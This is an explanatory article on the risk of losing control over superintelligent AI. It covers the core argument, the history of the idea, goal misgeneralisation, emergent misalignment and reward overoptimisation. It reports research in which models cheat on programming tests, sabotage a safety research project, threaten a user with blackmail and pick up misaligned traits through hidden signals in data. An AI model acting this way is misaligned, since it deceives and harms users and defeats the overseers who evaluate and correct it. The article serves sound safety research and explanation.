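# Loss of Control over Superintelligent Systems Whose Objectives Are Poorly Understood

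## The argument and the terms it uses

Loss of control over a superintelligent system is a hypothetical catastrophe in which the system pursues an objective that its designers did not intend, and people can no longer correct, redirect or stop it. A superintelligent system here means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes already study the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes loss of control among the areas for which it sets research priorities.

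The argument that such a catastrophe could happen without anyone wishing for it has five premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Training will give those systems objectives other than the ones their designers intended.
3. Nobody will be able to read those objectives reliably.
4. Strong pursuit of a wrong objective will harm people as a side effect.
5. People will be unable to correct the system in time.

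The argument needs all of its premises, and a critic can dispute each one separately. For instance, if developers could read a system's objective, they might notice an error in it and retrain the system before it did any damage. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's best-known advocates, asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of his claims Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) replied point by point, granting that AIs are not "automatically nice" but finding the neighbouring claims too full of jargon to judge.

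The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, divides the argument differently. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) treats the claim that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way as a separate step. The list above leaves that claim implicit in the premise about training. The argument depends on it, because a system with no steady objective could not be pursuing the wrong one.

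MIRI bases its premise that people will build such systems partly on precedent and partly on hardware. In the board game Go, AI programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The Go precedent is weaker than it looks, because a game ends with a clear winner and a program can play against itself as often as its owners like, whereas much human work has no such score. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, described three paths for progress up to 2030 as plausible: it could slow, keep its pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. But MIRI's argument doesn't set a date, and slower progress would only postpone the danger.

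### Misuse, incompetence and hatred

AI can do harm in other ways, and the remedies differ. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, sort the dangers by their source. They use "misdirected competence" for danger that comes from a system that is very good at some set of tasks, and distinguish it from incompetence and malicious use.

In malicious use, someone intends the harm. A criminal who gets a model to write an attack program has a working tool, and the obvious defence is to keep such tools from criminals. The argument about loss of control applies even if every developer and user means well.

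Incompetence is the more familiar kind of failure. Jha and colleagues mention predictive policing, where models learn shallow or biased associations from their training data. Better engineering tends to reduce these failures, but it can increase the danger from competent systems that pursue the wrong objectives. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover might consider even work to make language models state fewer falsehoods undesirable without specific countermeasures, because a system with a wrong objective could evade oversight more effectively if it understood its own situation better.

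The argument also does not require a machine that hates people. The essay *But why would the AI kill us* discusses Yudkowsky's often-repeated line, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you"; people are simply made of atoms that the system can put to another use. The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the more everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The program has no ill will towards the owner and works exactly as specified, but it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

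### The history of the idea

People feared rule by machines before computers existed, and Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* is a famous expression of that fear. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) includes this passage in his timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

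In a 1960 article, Wiener argued that the danger lay in the machine's purpose. He wrote that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also saw that automatic programming deprives designers of any effective understanding of how the machine reaches many of its conclusions. The article therefore already contains the worries that a machine's objectives may be wrong or unreadable and that correction may come too late.

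The concern about capability comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and held that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

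Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) focused mainly on machines that are indifferent to humans. It also emphasised human overconfidence, and Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft by warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at length, including the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources.

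Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the problem is the field's standard approach of building machines that achieve whatever objectives people give them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), restated the argument about loss of control for present-day neural networks, which developers train rather than design part by part, and called for an international halt to AI development.

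Russell's book describes a person who writes down an objective, perhaps the wrong one, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares discuss networks whose objectives nobody writes down.

### How developers make a large model

Machine learning was once much easier to follow. In the checkers programs Wiener described, people chose the factors that counted, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and the program learned from past games how heavily to weigh each one. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer. A large modern model also learns by adjusting numbers, but it has billions of them, and it finds the factors itself.

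Such a model, for example the language model behind a chatbot, is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on a transformed total. Bengio and colleagues describe a network for images in which the first layers may come to detect edges and deeper layers combine edges into faces. These features emerge as training changes the weights, without any engineer specifying them.

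Training starts with prediction. Suppose that a text reads "water boils at one hundred degrees" and the next word is "Celsius". The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the right word received. At a probability of 0.20 the penalty is 1.61; at 0.25 it is 1.39. The program then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Over a whole body of text, the quantity to reduce is

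$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the word, or strictly the fragment of a word, at position $t$. Developers run this procedure, known as pre-training, on billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

What comes out is good at continuing text and poor at doing what a user asks, so developers train it further. They may first give it good answers to imitate. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model produces answers of its own, something scores them, and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming an automatic check can often provide the score. For most other tasks developers collect human choices between outputs and train a second network, a reward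 model, to predict which output people would prefer. If $R(y)$ is the score of an answer $y$, the quantity to increase is the average score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)].$$

The score $R$ is outside the network and determines which way the weights move, but nobody stores it in the network as an instruction to follow.

In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer can find and change the line that produces a behaviour. A bank's program, for example, may contain a line that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. Programmers also write the code that trains and runs a model, and companies add hand-written filters and software that lets the model plan and use tools. But the code that runs the network specifies how to multiply and add, and no line in it determines when the model apologises, refuses or flatters. Those habits are spread across the weights, so a developer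 who dislikes one usually has to retrain the model and test the result. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours a model will exhibit.

### Objectives, proxies and misalignment

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or outcomes because they score highly on some objective. The objective is whatever the system's choices tend to maximise, which may differ from what the designers intended and from the training score. A chess program that searches possible moves for the best position is an optimiser. Training a language model optimises the network, but the resulting network is not necessarily an optimiser itself.

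Designers can seldom measure what they want, so they train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a reward model's score. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Wiener had the idea in 1960, when he warned that a machine that learned to wage war from a war game might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Bengio and colleagues cite a milder case from a real experiment, in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people who judged them, but were right no more often than before.

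Misalignment is a difference between a system's objective and its designers' intentions, but many writers use the word more loosely. Jha and colleagues find three distinct ideals under the heading of alignment: reliable performance of tasks, good effects on society, and the avoidance of takeover. By the standard of reliable performance, a chatbot that gets a date wrong is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues apply the word to an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, on the ground that nobody intended such output. The threat was unintended, but it may not have come from a lasting objective. The argument about superintelligence is about objectives, so an alarming output is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Reward hacking calls for the same caution, since a system can exploit a loophole in one test without having a general objective of exploiting loopholes.

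### What it means to lose control

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergency response, adopts this definition to limit itself to catastrophic cases. The framework allows for a range of catastrophic outcomes besides extinction, including one in which humanity survives at the margins.

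Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never establish what control is. They define it as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, disruption is enough to make people lose control, even if no machine gains it. They name four requirements for control: people must be able to set and reset goals; they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; they need enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and the goals of the parts of their system must agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

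A situation can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If thousands of separate AI tools, each under somebody's command, together disrupted a country's food supply, its people would have lost control in the sense of Chin and colleagues, though no AI system would be outside anyone's control. A system that copied itself onto servers nobody could find and then sat idle would meet the definition in the International AI Safety Report, but it would not yet have reduced people's ability to pursue their goals.

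Under the broader definition, loss of control can happen far below the level of superintelligence, and the potential for it has existed for a long time. The definition's proponents accept this, but it makes the term too broad to pick out the event that the five premises predict. A narrower definition is better for that purpose: people lose control when they can no longer correct, redirect or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them.

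The broader account is still useful because it shows where correction can fail and that an off switch is only part of the loop. Wiener compared such a failure to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no signal of their position, so the patient cannot stand. People who cannot tell what a machine is doing may likewise not know when to turn it off until it is too late. The sensing part of the loop is already under some strain. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

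## How training produces an objective that nobody wrote down

Suppose a company wants its language model to give truthful answers, including unwelcome ones. It has to convey that goal through human choices, a reward model and reinforcement learning, because it can't write the goal directly into the weights. Part of the goal can be lost at each step.

### From intention to trained model

The company starts by paying people to compare answers. The raters follow written guidelines, but they can only reward what they notice. A rater with two minutes and no medical training may well prefer a fluent but wrong answer about a drug dose to a clumsy but correct one. Such preferences would explain why human feedback made systems more persuasive but no more accurate in an experiment described in the International AI Safety Report.

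Then the company fits the reward model. The usual method gives every answer $a$ a score $r(a)$ and adjusts the scores until they reproduce the raters' choices under the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

If raters pick the longer of two answers 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher. The formula uses the raters' choices but not their reasons, so the longer answer gets the extra point whether it was more complete or only looked that way. The reward model must also extrapolate to score answers unlike any the raters saw.

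Reinforcement learning then favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model's scores, and researchers have formal results on how bad the outcome can be when a strong search optimises a slightly wrong score.

Even a model with a perfect training score may have learned an objective that its developers did not intend. Suppose the standard textbooks give the true answer to every training question. A model that aims at the truth and a model that aims to agree with the textbooks will then give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers will differ when they are asked a question that the textbooks get wrong.

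*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave these problems the names researchers still use. Outer misalignment is a gap between the training score and what the designers want, as when raters reward fluent errors. Inner misalignment is a gap between the training score and the objective the model has learned, as with the textbooks. A score that better matches what the designers want helps with outer misalignment but may do nothing for inner misalignment.

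Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no realistic training run produces a model that fully satisfies its score, however well the designers chose it. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a model does across all the situations it will ever meet, $\hat{f}$ is the trained model and $f^*$ the best possible one, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{f}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}.$$

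Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best weights, estimation error because the training data are a finite sample, and approximation error because the network is too small to represent the ideal solution. These errors cannot be negative, and in practice all three are greater than zero.

This is correct, but a system can fall short of an objective without having a different one. A chess program that runs out of time plays below its best but still chooses its moves to win. Of the three errors, mainly the estimation error can produce a different objective, because a finite sample changes what training rewards. Maier and colleagues give the example of image models that learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background.

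### Networks that search

Hubinger and colleagues were mostly worried about a special case, in which the trained network is itself an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and a trained network that searches a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". No programmer specifies the network's internal objective, which they call the mesa-objective.

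Why would training produce such a network, when it could produce a large collection of habits instead? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has a budget of effort $P$ and must prepare the network for $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ units of searching for itself costs $f(x)$, and the remainder goes into habits, spread across all $N$ situations. The total effort that bears on any one situation is then

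$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If each unit of search ability $x$ takes ten units of training effort, then $f(x) = 10x$ and the total becomes $P/N + x(1 - 10/N)$. Search therefore raises the total only when $N$, the number of kinds of situation, is more than ten, and its advantage grows with $N$. Similarly, plants rely on habits that evolution tuned in advance, whereas animals with brains can work out what to do in a place their ancestors never saw.

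The model's proponents concede that it makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One is that situations have nothing in common. Because real situations share a great deal, habits are easier to learn than the formula implies. Training that penalises slow computation also favours habits over search. The whole matter was theoretical in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in more advanced systems. Maier and colleagues cite later research in which networks developed optimisation algorithms that run while the network is in use. Many recent language models also compare plans in writing before they act, which is a visible form of search.

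If a network does search, its objective only has to match the training score on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere. They also describe a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor well until it discovers that the soil in a potted plant is an easier source of dust. Another robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist. It cleans only because it wrongly believes that dirt is destroyed when it vanishes into the bag, so it would start to misbehave once it learned that the dirt still exists.

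### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to show experimentally that an agent trained on the right score can learn the wrong objective. The experiments used small networks and simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers placed it at random in testing, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

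The score rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, so it was not faulty. Langosco and colleagues point out that an observer can tell the two kinds of failure apart. When the score is faulty, a system does something unwanted and scores well. Here the agent scored badly on the measure used to train it.

The agent could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall", so the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it carried on to the right. The training method also uses a second network, a critic, which estimates how promising each position is. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to those values. Two networks trained in the same run with the same reward had therefore learned different wrong proxies.

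A test of colour against shape gave a similar result. After training on mazes where the reward was a yellow line, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might not have guessed better.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins across the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to pursue the coin properly after it continued learning in the altered levels without any reward information from them. But all these remedies depend on access to the kind of situation in which the proxy fails. Such situations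 are easy to create for someone who has already thought of moving the coin, but harder for a system that will work in the open world, where a great many things may have happened to go together in training.

Langosco and colleagues are also careful to say that they have not shown a mesa-optimiser. An agent can run right without searching for anything.

### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

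Training a language model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, finished chat models on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selection of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none.

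The control experiments are more informative than the main result. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user explained that it was for teaching. The answers in the teaching version were identical, so the security flaws alone can't have caused the change. It seems to have depended on what sort of assistant would write such code without being asked.

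Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also produces it. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. The only training signal was a number from a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This carries far less information than thousands of written examples, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad change must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains something that corresponds to it.

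Researchers looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a short list of active features. Among 2.1 million features, they found one for a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good causal evidence, but it is stronger evidence of a character the model can adopt than of an objective it pursues.

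*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that the misalignment arises because narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that erosion isn't the whole explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary chat made up half the training data, only one of six fine-tuned models showed a significant effect, at 18%. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples.

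*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that misalignment that seems to have gone may only be hidden. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. After a second round of training on 10,000 harmless examples, the same request produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time.

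Filtering the data doesn't necessarily help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, even though a person reading the remaining sequences would have found nothing objectionable in them.

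### Reward hacking and a remedy for its side effects

In the experiments above, researchers deliberately supplied bad examples or rewarded bad answers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a case closer to accidental misalignment. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it got worse on tests of other misconduct, which had never been rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

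The score was wrong in the outer sense because it rewarded cheating. The sabotage, which no score rewarded, came from how the model generalised.

The remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to leave the faulty tests in place and add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated at a rate above 99%, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. As with the teaching version of the insecure code, the rewarded actions were much the same but the resulting model was different. A training score therefore does not by itself determine what a model learns, which also depends on what the rewarded behaviour implies in its context.

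In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, while those that never learned to cheat did not. With an inoculation prompt, the models that cheated scored about as well on the misalignment tests as those that never cheated. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their own replication, but their models showed little misalignment to begin with and the margins of error were wide.

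Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's view of cheating through training rather than by adding a line to the instructions. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model seemed to believe this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated view of cheating therefore did not predict how cheating would affect it. Jose and Stastny suspect that pre-training had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents weren't strong enough to break the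 link. They tested one model in one environment, with four or five runs for each condition, so the result may not carry over to larger models or larger sets of documents.

Inoculation prompts also have a weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious assistant. When tested without a prompt, it behaved much better than a model trained without the inoculation. But innocent prompts, such as one that described it as truth-seeking, brought the misalignment back. In a setting closer to Anthropic's, where the model trained on its own answers, only the exact inoculation prompt still triggered misaligned answers, 11.6% of the time.

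### Whether models have stable objectives

A model whose character changes with the formatting of a question is unlikely to pursue any objective steadily. The argument about loss of control depends on a lasting objective, so it matters whether models have one and whether they acquire one as they improve. Two measurements give conflicting evidence on this.

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale of values. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x$, and the model should prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability

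$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more capable the model, the better such a scale predicted its choices, and the rarer were cycles in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the values were ones that no developer would have asked for. GPT-4o's choices, for instance, implied that human lives in some countries were worth more than in others.

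*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measures mistakes. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into a part that is the same on every attempt (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance). Incoherence is the share that varies:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues measured how incoherent models' errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should score near 0, and one that fails at random should score near 1. Models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models and sometimes less. The researchers conclude that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent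 pursuit of a wrong goal.

Both results can be true, because consistent answers about hypothetical outcomes don't show that a model would act on them. Jha and colleagues observe that much of this research assumes that preferences adequately represent what a system optimises for. A model could have absorbed consistent opinions from its training text and still have no tendency to pursue any outcome.

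The incoherence measure has its own limits. It is a ratio, so it can rise while a system gets better. If squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance stays at 0.01, incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, although total error has dropped by four fifths. The measure also depends on tasks with a known right answer. An exam question gives a model few opportunities to pursue some other objective, so such an objective could easily go unmeasured. Variable behaviour is also compatible with a fixed aim, just as a chess player who wants to win every game may choose a different opening each day.

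Still, the finding about long tasks counts against the argument about loss of control, since a takeover would presumably be a long task. The best answer is that developers will try to train this weakness away, because a system that loses track of what it is doing halfway through a project has little commercial value. Whatever objective the system has would then become steadier too.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a more direct test of whether a system's behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which reliably went to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each. It becomes unmanageable for anything large, and nobody can yet run it on a language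 model.

### How many wrong objectives there are

The claim that training will produce an unintended objective often rests on a count of the objectives that fit the training data. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if many objectives fit the data equally well, a network that scores well could have any of them. They conclude that most networks that do well in training will have an unintended objective, because only one of the many is intended.

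The number of objectives that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of properties the target always has. Suppose that the target in the maze with red doors has ten such properties in training: it is a door, it is red, it stands at the end of a corridor, and so on. For any one or more of the ten, the objective "reach the thing that has these properties" fits the training data. That gives $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ objectives, and "reach the door" is only one of them.

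Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), object that the same reasoning leads to conclusions known to be false. They were criticizing a version about scheming, in which a system hides a wrong objective to get through training, but the objection applies to the general form. When a network learns to label photographs, far more functions label the training photographs correctly and all others wrongly than label both correctly. Counting these functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new photographs, but such networks do well. Training doesn't give every possible function an equal chance, so the number of bad functions doesn't show how likely they are.

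This is a sound objection to any argument that relies only on counting. Hubinger replied that the count should cover algorithms rather than functions, with simple algorithms weighted more heavily, which would also explain why networks generalise to new photographs. But that shifts the dispute from how many objectives fit the training data to which is easiest to learn. In the maze, a strong preference for simplicity removes nearly all of the 1,023 candidates and leaves the ten that involve a single property, so the outcome depends on which of those ten is easiest to learn. Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that some unintended objective will usually be simpler than the intended one. They note that people care directly about food and pain, and that this concern is much easier to build in than a concern for spreading their genes. But they offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy"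 and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

The comparison with photographs also has a weakness, because a network that labels new photographs correctly has usually been trained on photographs from the same source. The CoinRun agent also generalised very well by that standard, since it handled new levels competently as long as the coin stayed on the right. Belrose and Pope's objection gives a good reason to expect sensible behaviour in familiar circumstances, but less reason to expect a system to pursue the intended objective when things that always occurred together in training no longer do. A superintelligent system would create many such circumstances by its own actions.

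Experiments suggest that training neither picks an objective at random nor reliably produces the intended one. The CoinRun agent learned a simple objective close to the intended one, and training on a few varied levels mostly corrected it. In language models, later training seems to select among characters the model already learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can bring out a bad character, and a couple of hundred harmless examples can restore a decent one, at least on ordinary questions. If this pattern holds, training selects from far fewer candidates than the counting argument assumes, and some of them are good. The pattern may not hold for systems that get much more of their ability from reinforcement learning and much less from human text.

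## Why pursuing an approximate objective very hard can end badly

The fourth premise of the argument is that pursuing a wrong objective very hard will harm people as a side effect. This premise matters most when the objective is only slightly wrong, because developers would probably notice a large error. An objective close to the intended one may still be good enough. A tutor who aims at exam results rather than education still teaches pupils a great deal, and a chatbot that aims to please its raters still answers most questions correctly. Researchers have studied the premise in small experiments with reward models and proved several theorems about it. How far the theorems apply to real systems depends on their assumptions.

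### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law comes from economics but applies well beyond it. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of an academic department that tries to publish as many papers as possible. At first its research improves too. But time is limited, and eventually the easiest way to publish more is to write many variations of the same paper, so the number of papers keeps rising while the research gets worse.

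Goodhart's law can apply even if a proxy is almost always right. Searching for the highest score favours outcomes that the proxy overrates as well as good ones, and a more thorough search finds more overrated outcomes. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rating program reports the quality exactly, except that one answer in a million triggers a fault that adds between 10 and 100 points. Someone who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating will nearly always get an excellent answer, with an average quality of 3.2. If they generate three million answers and use the same program, there is a 95% chance that at least one triggers the fault. If one does, it will almost certainly get the highest rating, because correct ratings above 6 are very rare even among three million answers. The chosen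 answer will then be, on average, hardly better than one picked at random.

Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work to describe the general pattern. If $G$ is the true value of an outcome and $M$ its proxy score, the error is $\xi = M - G$. The result of hard optimisation depends on whether very large values of $G$ or very large errors become rare faster. If large errors are rarer, the highest scores still belong to good outcomes and further optimisation still helps ("benign Goodhart"). If large errors are more common, the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring outcomes can fall to zero, which makes further optimisation useless ("weak Goodhart"), or turn negative, which makes it harmful ("strong Goodhart").

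Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a reason to worry, but they have no measurements to support it. They concede that nobody can work out how common large errors are, since nobody can write down the true goal, so it remains open whether such errors are common or rare. The mathematical proofs also cover only particular families of probability distributions.

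### Overoptimisation in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Because human judgments are expensive to collect in bulk, they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of humans. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on data labelled by the first. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked both scores. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

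A simple formula describes the gold score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. The gain is largest at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. If $\alpha/\beta = 3$, the gain peaks at a distance of 7.4 and is back to zero at 20.1.

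Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a given distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A developer could do as well by stopping the optimisation early. Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they were better to begin with, but they overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. This is some evidence against the idea that capability by itself makes overoptimisation worse. But a more capable system may also be able to search further from its starting point, and in these experiments the gold score fell when the model moved too far.

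Developers have since adopted methods that train a model directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, even though they have no proxy score to exploit. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of human ones. The formula above fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Raters tend to favour long answers, but correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

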